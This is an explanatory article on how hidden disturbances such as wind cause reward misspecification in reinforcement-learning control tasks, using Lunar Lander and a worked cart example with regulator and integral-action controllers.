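# Reward misspecification caused by hidden disturbances in control tasks

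## Rewards, disturbances and who can observe them

In reinforcement learning, a person sets a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a system's behaviour, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the largest total. Reward misspecification occurs when that behaviour is not what the person wanted. In control tasks, such as landing a craft or balancing a pole on a cart, one cause is a hidden disturbance, something that acts on the system but that the person writing the reward cannot observe. Examples include wind, an extra payload, friction and a motor that pulls to one side. Little research addresses reward misspecification caused by hidden disturbances, and most of the relevant work is on reward design, reward inference, partial observability and robust control.

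Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning, includes *Lunar Lander*, a small simulated task that shows how the problem arises. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad by firing a main engine or one of two side engines. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, while each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. The last step adds 100 points if the craft has come to rest and subtracts 100 if it has crashed or left the screen.

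In still air these terms are reasonably consistent, since an upright craft is usually under control and extra fuel is waste. But the library also has a wind setting, off by default, and turning it on doesn't change the reward. To hold its place against a steady crosswind, the craft must either lean, so that part of the main engine's thrust points upwind, or keep a side engine firing, and both lose points. Firing the main engine for a hundred extra frames subtracts 30 points, while coming to rest anywhere on the ground, on or off the pad, earns 100. A designer who assumed still air and expected a landing on the pad could therefore find that, in enough wind, landing beside it scores higher. Whether it does depends on the strength of the wind and the size of the other terms, so nobody can tell from the reward alone. Researchers do use the same reward in both conditions. *Teaching Agents the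 "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026), for instance, trains its comparison methods on the default reward with and without wind.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The state is everything about the present that helps to predict what comes next. For the lander in still air, this means its position, velocity, angle and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent is the program that applies it. Control engineers call the environment a plant and the agent a controller, and they use costs instead of rewards, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement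 Learning*.

The return is the discounted total of the rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one point after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. The choice of $\gamma$ matters for slow disturbances. With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.95$, the policy's horizon is about two seconds, and a penalty ten seconds away is discounted to less than one per cent of its size, so a drift that takes that long to do harm barely affects the return.

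An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning searches for one by trial and error, without needing a formula for the transitions. Some algorithms estimate the return that follows each action in each state, correct the estimate after every step and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the return. Both kinds produce a learned policy. An engineer can also write a hand-designed policy from a model or a rule of thumb. Lunar Lander comes with one, a heuristic that lands the craft.

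A disturbance is an influence on the motion that the controller does not choose. With $w$ for the disturbance, the transition reads

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t).$$

The true dynamics are this function with the $w$ that really occurs. The designer's model is the dynamics the designer assumes when writing the reward. For a lander in supposedly still air, it is the same function with $w = 0$. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, whereas the designer has to supply the reward. Since $R(s,a)$ has no $w$ in it, wind changes the return only through the states the craft ends up in and the actions it takes to get there. A reward can therefore look complete and still omit the wind, which is what makes the task hard.

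### When the observation is not the state

Lunar Lander passes eight numbers to the policy, and wind is not among them. If the craft is moving to the right, the push at the start or the wind may have caused it, and the eight numbers at that instant can be identical in both cases. The two cases need different commands because the sideways speed stays roughly constant after a push but keeps growing in wind.

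A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases. It adds an observation $o$, which depends on the state without revealing all of it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, call the lander's difficulty state aliasing: two histories end in the same observation but warrant different beliefs. A belief here is a probability distribution over the states the system may be in, and Bayes' rule updates it after every action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$:

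$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief and the dynamics $P$. The factor $\Phi$ then reweights each candidate state by how probable it makes the new observation. To track wind, one includes $w$ in the state. If calm air and a rightward wind are equally likely at first, and the next velocity reading is four times as probable in wind as in calm, the belief in wind rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

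The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing actions. Computing it exactly is infeasible in most realistic problems and also requires knowing $P$ and $\Phi$, so practitioners use substitutes. Murphy lists the common ones, which are to give the policy the last few observations instead of one, or to use a recurrent network, whose internal memory summarises the past.

### How disturbances vary

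How much the agent loses by not observing $w$ depends on how $w$ changes over time. A constant disturbance, such as a thruster that is two degrees out of alignment, is the same in every flight. Training on the real craft will tend to compensate for it, because the policy can learn a fixed correction that works well in every flight without estimating $w$. A policy trained in a simulator without the fault won't learn that correction.

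Payload, by contrast, takes a new value at the start of each episode (each attempt at the task) and keeps it to the end, so no single correction works for every episode. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) gave this case its standard form in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, using bats of different lengths and cups holding different amounts of liquid as examples. They assume that the agent knows when the parameter has changed, as it does when someone hands it a new bat. Given the parameter, each episode is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the parameter stays constant while the agent estimates it, which makes the problem considerably easier than a general POMDP. Their reward does not depend on the parameter, though later definitions, such as those in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) and *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), allow it to. The original definition fits hidden disturbances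 better, because wind changes how the craft moves but the person still wants it to land on the pad.

Other disturbances change at every step. If each value is independent of earlier ones, one can average over $w$, which gives a transition function with a wider spread of outcomes, and the task remains an ordinary Markov decision process. Turbulence is usually correlated over time, though. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, simulate turbulence that fades over 40 to 100 frames, while their policy acts every three frames. The turbulence at one decision therefore has a correlation of about 0.93 to 0.97 with the turbulence at the next, and an agent that tracked the turbulence could use this to help predict it. The same simulator also has gusts that last one to 2.7 seconds.

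Lunar Lander's wind mixes two of these kinds. Its strength is $\tanh(\sin(2k(t+C)) + \sin(\pi k(t+C)))$, with $k = 0.01$, times a maximum that the user sets, so it swings with periods of about 200 and 314 steps. Only the offset $C$ is random, and the program draws it once per episode. An agent that had the formula and worked out $C$ from the craft's motion could forecast the wind for the rest of the flight.

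A disturbance may also depend on the state. In Chowdhury and Joshi's model of the atmosphere, the mean wind weakens towards the ground, and its strength at an altitude of 30 units is between 50 and 79 per cent of its strength at 300. The controller determines how long the craft stays up in the stronger wind, so a change of reward can change the disturbance the craft meets. Flights under one policy may therefore poorly predict the conditions under another.

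Disturbances can also enter at different places. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) separates actuator errors, where the motor does not deliver the commanded force, from outside forces such as a tap on the top of a pole or wind on a drone. Both fall under $w$. The paper's third category, errors added to the observations, does not, because these errors change what the controller receives and affect the motion only through the controller's actions.

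### Where rewards come from

A designer who writes a reward by hand picks quantities that seem to matter, such as distance and tilt, and adds them up with weights. The designer then trains a policy and changes the weights until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found some version of this trial and error in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

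Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so these methods need a further assumption, for example that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward.

In comparison-based reward learning, a person repeatedly picks the better of two trajectories. An algorithm fits a reward to these choices, typically assuming that the person prefers the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(\beta(G_1 - G_2))$. Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the choices follow the difference in returns.

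Reward inference usually means estimating a reward from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback. A hand-written reward also involves inference. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wants in the settings where the designer tried it out, and as much weaker evidence elsewhere. On this reading, a reward that somebody tuned in still air gives almost no evidence of what the designer wants in wind.

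### Who fails to observe the disturbance

The designer, the evaluator and the agent may each be unable to observe $w$, but in different senses. The designer works before the flight, so the disturbance is hidden from the designer if their model omits it. The evaluator, a person who judges or compares flights, usually works afterwards from a recording. The agent needs $w$, or a decent estimate of it, in time to act.

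| Who cannot observe *w* | What this can spoil | In the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The written reward: its terms and weights suit motion without the disturbance | A penalty meant for sloppy flying also charges for leaning into the wind |
| Evaluator | The feedback: the evaluator credits or blames the policy for what the disturbance did | On a video that does not show the wind, a necessary lean looks like a mistake |
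| Agent | The control: the policy reacts late, or makes an average correction that suits no particular wind | The craft corrects only after the wind has already changed its speed |

Each of these gaps can exist without the others. Chowdhury and Joshi wrote the weather into their simulator and compute the reward from the simulator's true state, but they don't give the policy the wind. The policy works from noisy measurements and has no memory. *WAND* (2026), on quadrotors that fly among obstacles, also assumes that the agent cannot measure the wind directly, but its reward accounts for the disturbance. One term penalises too little clearance in the direction of the estimated push, and it requires more clearance when the push is stronger. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), the learned policy observes the full state, but the human who compares its trajectories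 observes only part of it.

A lander with a perfect wind sensor and the old reward has a gap only on the designer's side. The policy can respond to every gust, but the reward still penalizes it for leaning. The sensor may even make the fault more obvious, since a policy with better information can follow the reward more closely. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) explains why better control doesn't fix the problem. A person chooses a reward based on what they believe about the task, and a sensor on the lander doesn't change what the designer believed when writing the reward. The reward is misspecified if it meets the person's expectations in their model of the task but has an optimal policy that violates at least one of them under the true dynamics.

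The gaps tend to occur together because they share causes. A designer can use the same windless simulator to picture the task, train the policy and record the behaviour that people judge. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) identifies the underlying assumption in reward design that the modelled environment is stable and matches the real dynamics. The designer is often also the evaluator. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the work as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward, and it warns that video is a weak basis for judging quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force. Wind is just as hard to see, so a designer who watches the lander lean without knowing that it is windy may well raise the penalty on tilt and make the reward worse.

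Disturbances and model errors can also corrupt a reward inferred from data. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (2020) notes that when a disturbance acts on a demonstrator, the recorded trajectories are no longer optimal for the demonstrator's own reward. Anyone who fits a reward to them without allowing for $w$ may mistake the effects of the disturbance for preferences. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how an inexact model of the dynamics produces wrong beliefs about the hidden state. Those beliefs distort the description of the trajectories that people compared, which causes errors in the estimated reward.

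A bad landing is therefore hard to interpret. A lander that comes down beside the pad in a crosswind may be collecting the highest return its reward allows. The reward may instead be sound, with a policy that cannot estimate the wind. Or someone may have fitted the reward to the choices of an evaluator who misread earlier flights. The recording of the landing looks the same in each case.

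## Deciding whether the reward is at fault

Telling these cases apart requires describing what the person wanted without relying on the reward. Otherwise, the return is the only measure of a landing, and a craft that collects the highest return counts as a success wherever it lands. Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University first used goals to describe what the person wanted, and later replaced them with limits on how often a system visits certain states.

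### Goals that leave something out

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) starts with deterministic planning problems. A state is a list of facts, an action adds some facts and deletes others, and a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. The person has a full goal $G^*$ in mind but states only part of it, $G^H$. The stated goal is misaligned if, under the robot's real dynamics, some sequence of actions achieves $G^H$ but not $G^*$.

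In their example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's optimal plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, but the person wanted good ones. The person also offers a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan, but it can simulate the plan in the person's model and look at the end state the person imagined, which must contain everything in $G^*$. That state includes the good leaves, but also the fact that the robot used a ladder, which the person doesn't care about, so the robot has to ask which facts matter.

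Mechergui and Sreedharan wrote an algorithm that asks about the most informative facts first and stops once it has a plan that covers everything still in doubt. They tested it on 25 standard planning problems, creating the person's incorrect model by deleting random parts of the real one. In 13 problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve the whole imagined end state. In a block-stacking domain, it still asked most of the possible questions, for example an average of 6.4 out of 7. The algorithm requires the person's model, and even with that model, the problem is at least as hard as classical planning.

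People leave out requirements when they don't imagine things being any other way. Someone who asks for tea doesn't mention water, because they don't imagine tea made without it. Asking "is that all you want?" doesn't help, since they will say yes. Similarly, a designer who pictures still air has no reason to mention what the craft should do when it drifts, because in their model it doesn't drift.

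### Expectations and misspecified rewards

Goals of this kind can't express "land on the pad in nine flights out of ten". Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, the preprint of *Expectation Alignment*, therefore move to Markov decision processes. They call everything in the process except the reward a domain, and they use two of them:

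$$\mathcal{D}^H = \langle S, A^H, T^H, \gamma^H, s_0 \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{D}^R = \langle S, A^R, T^R, \gamma^R, s_0 \rangle.$$

The human's domain $\mathcal{D}^H$ is the designer's model, here a lander in still air. The robot's domain $\mathcal{D}^R$ has the true dynamics, here the same lander in wind. Both have the same states $S$ and start $s_0$, but the framework also works if each of the robot's states corresponds to one of the human's and no human state is left over. The wind can therefore be part of the state in the robot's domain alone, since dropping it gives such a correspondence.

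The occupancy frequency of a state is the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in it:

$$x^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. (The preprint's equations leave it out, which only changes the scale.) An expectation is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k\rangle$ of a set of states, a relation such as $>$, $\leq$ or $=$, and a number $k$ between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies it if the total frequency of the states in $S_e$ stands in that relation to $k$. For the lander, one could write $\langle \text{pad}, >, 0\rangle$ and $\langle \text{crashed}, =, 0\rangle$, treating a finished flight as staying in its last state forever. The frequencies depend on the dynamics, so the same policy can satisfy both expectations in still air and violate both in wind.

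Values of $k$ other than zero need care, because discounting makes the pad frequency depend on when the craft lands as well as whether it lands. A craft that lands at step $t$ and stays there has a pad frequency of $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a craft that always lands at step 200 has a pad frequency of only 0.13. If a designer sets $k = 0.5$ to mean "in half of the flights", a craft that lands on every flight at the same step must do so by step 68 to meet the requirement.

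Given a domain and a reward, a planning function returns the policies that the designer thinks the agent might choose. A reward is human-sufficient if all of these policies satisfy every expectation in $\mathcal{D}^H$. For example, Lunar Lander's reward is human-sufficient if the designer believes that any policy that maximises it in still air will land on the pad without crashing, and evaluates those policies correctly. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in $\mathcal{D}^R$ violates an expectation, for example by landing beside the pad to save fuel. A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies every expectation in $\mathcal{D}^R$, whatever return it earns.

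These definitions exclude some bad rewards. A reward that already produces crashes in still air is not human-sufficient, so it doesn't count as misspecified here, and the designer should find that mistake in the simulator. The definitions also cover only optimal policies, which training rarely produces. If a reward's optimal policy lands on the pad but scores only a tenth of a point more than landing in the field, the reward is not misspecified, but a slightly suboptimal agent may well land in the field.

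If no policy can satisfy all the expectations in $\mathcal{D}^R$, then every optimal policy violates at least one, and every human-sufficient reward counts as misspecified. For example, if the wind is stronger than the engines, the reward is misspecified under this definition even though no other reward would help. Anyone using the definition to find a fault therefore has to check first that some policy can satisfy the expectations.

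### The order of diagnosis

Sreedharan and Mechergui don't set out a diagnostic procedure, but one follows from their definitions once they are extended to an agent that cannot observe everything:

1. Check whether any policy with the agent's information can meet the expectations under the true dynamics. If none can, the task or the sensors are at fault.
2. If one can, check whether the optimal policies for the written reward meet them. If not, the reward is at fault.
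3. If they do and the deployed policy still fails, training or controller design is at fault.

For a small task in which the agent observes the full state, linear programming can settle feasibility. The unknowns are the frequencies $x(s,a)$ with which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. They must be non-negative and obey the dynamics:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{1}[s=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T^R(s',a',s).$$

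The expectations are linear limits on the same numbers, so a solver can report whether any solution exists. A strict limit such as "above 0" becomes "at least some small number". The reward doesn't appear in the program. Sreedharan and Mechergui use such programs to decide which states to ask the person about.

When the wind is hidden, the program solves an easier problem than the agent faces. Writing down $T^R$ requires including the wind in the state, so the solution is a policy that observes the wind. If even a policy of that kind cannot meet the standard, the task is at fault, and someone has to fit stronger engines or accept a lower standard. If one can, the agent may still lack the information to carry it out. For example, a craft might have so little fuel that it must choose which way to lean before any drift shows, with wind from the left or the right equally likely. A policy that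 observes the wind could land every time, but one that doesn't will choose the wrong lean in half of the flights. If the person expects nine successes in ten, the missing sensor is at fault, and neither longer training nor a new reward will fix the problem.

In larger tasks nobody can solve these programs exactly, but a controller that meets the expectations using only the agent's sensors proves that the expectations are feasible. Repeated training failures don't prove them infeasible, since all the runs may share a bad reward or a bad algorithm. This is a good reason to write a controller by hand, even if nobody intends to deploy it.

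Whether a reward is at fault can depend on what the agent observes, so one has to judge it by comparing policies that have the same information as the agent. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for landing on the pad, 60 for open ground and −100 for tipping over, and the person needs at least 70 per cent of flights to reach the pad. An agent that observes the wind always reaches the pad and gets 100. An agent without a wind sensor would reach the pad in 75 per cent of flights if it tried, and tip over in the rest, for an average of 50. Its optimal policy is therefore to land on open ground for 60, even though trying for the pad would meet the person's requirement. The reward is at fault for this agent but not for the one with the sensor. The designer could fix the problem by either changing the reward or buying the sensor.

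Finding the optimal policy is usually impractical too, but comparing returns can help show whether the reward is at fault. We can take an engineer's controller that lands on the pad in wind, and use the written reward to score both it and the learned policy in the same winds. If the controller scores higher, the learned policy is not optimal and training has failed, whether or not the reward is also wrong. If the learned policy scores higher while landing in the field, the reward ranks a failure above a known success. This isn't quite proof of misspecification, because another successful policy might score higher still, but I would struggle to find better evidence in a task too large to solve.

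The reward does not need checking if the policy was designed by hand, because the policy was not obtained by maximising a reward. If the expectations are feasible and the policy fails, the fault is in its design.

 

One fault can also mask another, so training may still fail after a team corrects the reward. The team should then repeat the same checks.

### Whether one reward can serve both models

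Even when a designer learns that the reward is at fault, there may be no better one that works both in still air and in wind. By Theorem 1 of Sreedharan and Mechergui, for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified in the robot's domain.

The published example has two switches. In the designer's model, the first leads to a safe end state and the second to an unsafe one, but under the true dynamics the reverse is true. Rewards are assigned to state-action pairs, and the end states allow no action, so the designer can only reward the choice of switch. A human-sufficient reward must give the first switch at least as many points as the second, while a reward that works under the true dynamics must give the second strictly more. No reward can do both. A tie fails under the true dynamics because pressing the wrong switch would also be optimal.

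The argument is valid, but it depends on the rule that an end state gives no reward. If each end state had a single action, "stay", that was rewarded in the safe state and penalised in the unsafe one, one reward function would work in both domains. Attaching rewards to states alone, as in the paper's experiments, would also remove the difficulty. The theorem has only a proof sketch, and the appendix covers only Propositions 1 to 4. In an earlier version of the sketch, the person would like the robot to visit two sets of states, but each set makes the robot slip into forbidden states in one of the domains. Rewarding both sets and penalising the forbidden states heavily enough would solve that case too.

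If the expectations only require reaching one set of states and never entering another, some single reward works in every domain, provided that the task is finite, some policy meets the expectations in each domain, and end states can carry rewards. In a landing task, for example, the designer can give one point for time on the pad and subtract $c$ points for time in a crashed state. A policy that sometimes lands and never crashes has a positive return. Only finitely many policies risk a crash, so one of them has the lowest crash frequency, and a large enough $c$ makes all their returns negative. Every optimal policy then lands without crashing. If several winds are possible, the designer uses the largest $c$ that any of them requires.

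This breaks down when the expectations set limits other than zero, as they must if gusts make some risk of crashing unavoidable. Suppose the person wants at least 90 per cent of flights on the pad and at most 2 per cent crashed, with the rest landing safely beside it. Suppose also that all flights take equally long, so that discounting affects them equally, and that these policies are among those available:

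| Dynamics | Policy | On the pad | Crashed | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's model | Careful | 90% | 1% | Yes |
| Designer's model | Fast | 96% | 4% | No |
| True dynamics | Direct | 90% | 2% | Yes |
| True dynamics | Timid | 88% | 0% | No |

Suppose a landing on the pad earns $r$ points, a crash loses $c$ points and a landing beside the pad earns nothing. The careful policy beats the fast one only if $0.90r - 0.01c > 0.96r - 0.04c$, which means $c > 2r$. The direct policy beats the timid one only if $0.90r - 0.02c > 0.88r$, which means $c < r$. Both can hold only if $r$ is negative and a crash earns points, and then the best policy is to crash on purpose. So the conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds for rewards based on outcomes, though it needs a different example. Adding rewards for the manner of flying might solve the problem, but the designer would need to know the true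 dynamics to choose them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) fully proves a related result, that a task may be realisable in each of several environments separately while no single reward realises it in all of them. A task here can be a set of acceptable policies, and a reward realises it if those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. For a known, finite list of environments, an efficient algorithm finds a common reward whenever one exists. The impossibility result gives Theorem 1 some support but doesn't imply it, because it keeps the acceptable policies the same across environments, whereas a lander needs different policies in still air and in wind to satisfy the same expectation.

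Under Theorem 1, there may be no reward that both works under the true dynamics and looks right to a designer who assumes still air. Someone who knew the true dynamics and had an acceptable policy could always write a reward for it, by subtracting a point for each departure from its actions. Hand-written control rewards often have this problem because they resemble points for a choice of switch. Penalties on tilt and fuel favor a way of flying that suits the designer's model. Sreedharan and Mechergui note that people put solution strategies into rewards along with the goals.

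### The case for a true reward

Sreedharan and Mechergui conclude that it no longer makes sense to speak of a true reward, which rules out methods that try to recover one, such as *Inverse Reward Design*. That conclusion is too strong for a theorem about some pairs of domains, and even the table above can be reconciled with a true reward. A person whose true reward is one point for the pad and minus three for a crash would choose the careful policy in the designer's model. In wind, they would choose the timid policy, which misses the 90 per cent target by two percentage points but never crashes. Many people would be happy with that. The impossibility arises only if both limits are absolute, as they might be if a regulator had set them. If the limits only roughly describe what the person wants, a reward that weighs pads against crashes describes the person better.

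Expectations can also go out of date in the same way as rewards. A designer who pictures still air may expect the craft never to tilt by more than five degrees. In a crosswind, there may be no policy that meets this expectation. The diagnosis would then be that the task is at fault, when the actual problem is the expectation, which the designer would drop on hearing about the wind. Sreedharan and Mechergui say that expectations transfer directly between domains, which seems right for "land on the pad" but wrong for "stay upright".

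*Inverse Reward Design* assumes that a true reward exists and calls the written one a proxy for it. The designer is likely to have written a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the environment where the designer expected to use it. With $\tilde\theta$ for the proxy's weights, $\theta^*$ for the true weights, $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, the assumption reads

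$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\theta^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over $\theta^*$ given the proxy. The proxy affects this distribution only through the behaviour it produces in $\tilde M$, so the method cannot distinguish between true rewards that favour the same behaviour there.

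The paper tests this on a grid where a robot drives to a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The designer forgot about lava, which is absent from the training map but covers about 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally may drive straight through it. Under the inference, any weight on lava fits the training map equally well. The robot then plans for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards, which keeps it off the lava. This also worked with 50 raw sensor features instead of a lava detector, but less well when the proxy depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

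For the lander, good flights in still air end upright whether the penalty on tilt is small or large, so the method would correctly leave open how much the designer minds tilt in wind. Planning for the worst case could then do harm, because some of the plausible rewards heavily penalise tilt, and a lander that must also do well under those may stay upright and drift off the pad. The paper acknowledges the general problem that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things along with bad ones, and suggests asking the designer follow-up questions.

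The mathematics does not require the training and test dynamics to match. The method can simulate the proxy in still air and plan in wind, as long as it is given both dynamics. But the experiments changed only the terrain and its features, not how the robot moved, so they provide no evidence about changed dynamics. The distribution is only over $\theta^*$, so an agent that cannot observe the wind has to estimate it by some other means before it can predict what any plan will do. The true reward must also be among the candidates, which are all weighted sums of the chosen features. The table above shows that the right candidate may not exist if the person's limits are absolute and the features describe only outcomes.

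A disturbance hidden while the reward is being designed causes a further error, because the method requires an accurate $\tilde M$. Suppose the designer tuned the reward on a real craft in a light breeze that nobody noticed, and lowered the tilt penalty until the craft held its place. The low penalty is evidence that the designer accepts leaning. A robot that assumes the tests took place in still air will calculate that the craft would have flown upright at any penalty, and will ignore that evidence.

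## A worked example with a constant hidden force

The lander is too complicated to work out its optimal policy by hand, so this section uses a much smaller system. This system doesn't model any real machine, and its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A cart has to stand at a marked spot. Its distance from the mark is $x$, the controller's command is $u$, and a constant force $w$ also acts on it:

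$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w, \qquad a = 0.5.$$

Because $a$ is 0.5, the cart loses half its distance from the mark at every step when nothing pushes it, as if a spring tied it there. The designer expects $x$ to settle within 0.1 of the mark and writes a cost for each step, which is the reward with its sign reversed:

$$c_t = x_t^2 + \rho u_t^2, \qquad \rho = 4.$$

The designer believes that $w = 0$, but actually $w = 1$. The agent observes $x$ but not $w$. The aim is to minimise the long-run average cost per step, without discounting, which keeps the formulas simple.

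The penalty on $u$ is standard practice. *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, explains that minimising the error alone generally leads to indefinitely large commands. It advises solving the problem for many values of $\rho$ and picking one that gives a small enough error without excessive commands. But the chapter states this basic problem without disturbances, and in the designer's model every positive $\rho$ eventually brings the cart to the mark. Trying out values in that model shows how quickly the cart returns and how much effort that takes, but not where the cart will stop when something pushes on it.

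### The cheapest resting point

If the cart is at rest, $x_{t+1} = x_t = x$, so the command must be $u = (1-a)x - w$. The cost of staying at $x$ is therefore

$$c(x) = x^2 + \rho\big((1-a)x - w\big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest resting point:

$$x^* = \frac{\rho(1-a)w}{1+\rho(1-a)^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 4 \times 0.25} = 1.$$

The command there is $-0.5$ and the cost is $1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2$ per step. The spring and the controller each provide half of the force needed to resist $w$. Holding the cart on the mark would remove the error cost of 1, but the command would have to double to $-1$, which would raise the effort cost from 1 to 4. Doing nothing would let the cart drift to $x = 2$, which also costs 4 per step.

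That tie occurs only when $\rho = 1/(1-a)^2$. With $\rho = 5$, doing nothing would score better than perfect control. A smaller $\rho$ isn't necessarily safe either. With $\rho = 1$, which weights error and effort equally, the best-scoring resting point would be 0.4, still four times as far from the target as the designer allows.

Moving around can't lower the cart's long-run average cost. For any bounded motion, the long-run averages of $x$ and $u$ satisfy the same equation as a cart at rest. The cost is convex, so the average cost is at least the cost of those averages, which is at least 2. Every policy with the lowest long-run cost must therefore keep the cart near 1 almost all the time, which violates the expectation. Whether the reward fails depends on the size of the force. With $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 4$, the lowest-cost resting point equals $w$, so the same reward would be fine for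 any force up to 0.1.

*Optimal Control in Both Steady State and Transient Process with Unknown Disturbances* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for linear systems in continuous time. Under a constant disturbance, a quadratic cost has a unique optimal resting point, and the optimal controller steers the system towards that point instead of zero. Without a disturbance, the point is zero and the controller reduces to the usual one.

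### Three controllers

The usual controller is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the policy that minimises a quadratic cost in a linear system. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses it as a baseline for connecting reinforcement learning with control, partly because its solution is simple. The command is a fixed multiple of the state, $u = -Kx$, with no constant term.

To find the gain $K$ for the designer's model, suppose that the total future cost from $x$ is $px^2$ for some number $p$. The best command now minimises the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it:

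$$px^2 = \min_u \left[x^2 + \rho u^2 + p(ax+u)^2\right].$$

The minimum is at $u = -\frac{ap}{\rho + p}x$. Putting this back into the equation gives

$$p = 1 + \frac{a^2\rho p}{\rho + p}.$$

This is the one-dimensional case of the Riccati equation, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives for matrices in the same way. With $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 4$, it becomes $p^2 + 2p - 4 = 0$. The positive solution is $p = \sqrt5 - 1 \approx 1.236$, so $K \approx 0.118$.

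This gain is low because the spring does most of the work in the designer's model. A cart that starts at 1 is within 0.1 of the mark after three steps. With the force present, any stable policy $u = -Kx$ comes to rest where

$$x = \frac{w}{1-a+K}.$$

For the regulator this is $1/0.618 \approx 1.62$. The command there is about $-0.19$, and the cost is $2.62 + 0.15 \approx 2.76$.

The next controller has the same form, but a learning algorithm chooses its gain by trial and error in the real system, with the force acting. It is memoryless, meaning that its command depends only on the present $x$. Its long-run cost is

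$$\frac{1+\rho K^2}{(1-a+K)^2},$$

which is lowest at $K = 0.5$. The cart then rests at 1 with a cost of 2, so training has found the cheapest resting point without the agent ever observing or estimating the force.

Other policies come to rest at the same point. The discrete-time counterpart of Li and colleagues' optimal controller is $u = -0.5 - 0.118(x - 1)$, which keeps the regulator's gain and adds a constant. Starting from the mark, its total cost is about 0.76 lower than that of the policy with gain 0.5. The saving comes from the move to the resting point, after which both policies incur a cost of 2 per step indefinitely.

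The last controller has integral action, which means that it adds up past errors and responds to the sum as well as to the present error. One version keeps the regulator's gain and adds a small term:

$$u_t = -0.118x_t - 0.1z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + x_t.$$

If the cart stays on one side of the mark, $z$ keeps growing and the controller pushes harder. The system can be at rest only when $z$ stops changing, which requires $x = 0$. At rest, $z$ is 10 and supplies the command of $-1$ that cancels the force. If the cart starts at the mark, the force pushes it out to 1.43 before the controller brings it back, and from step 14 onwards it stays within 0.1 of the mark.

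Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, prove that this works for any system that reaches a steady state, linear or not. A constant non-zero error would make the sum grow forever, so the command couldn't be constant. The proof assumes a steady state, but too high an integral gain can make the system oscillate or become unstable. Integral action is still very common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4 per cent of the controllers combined a proportional term with an integral one.

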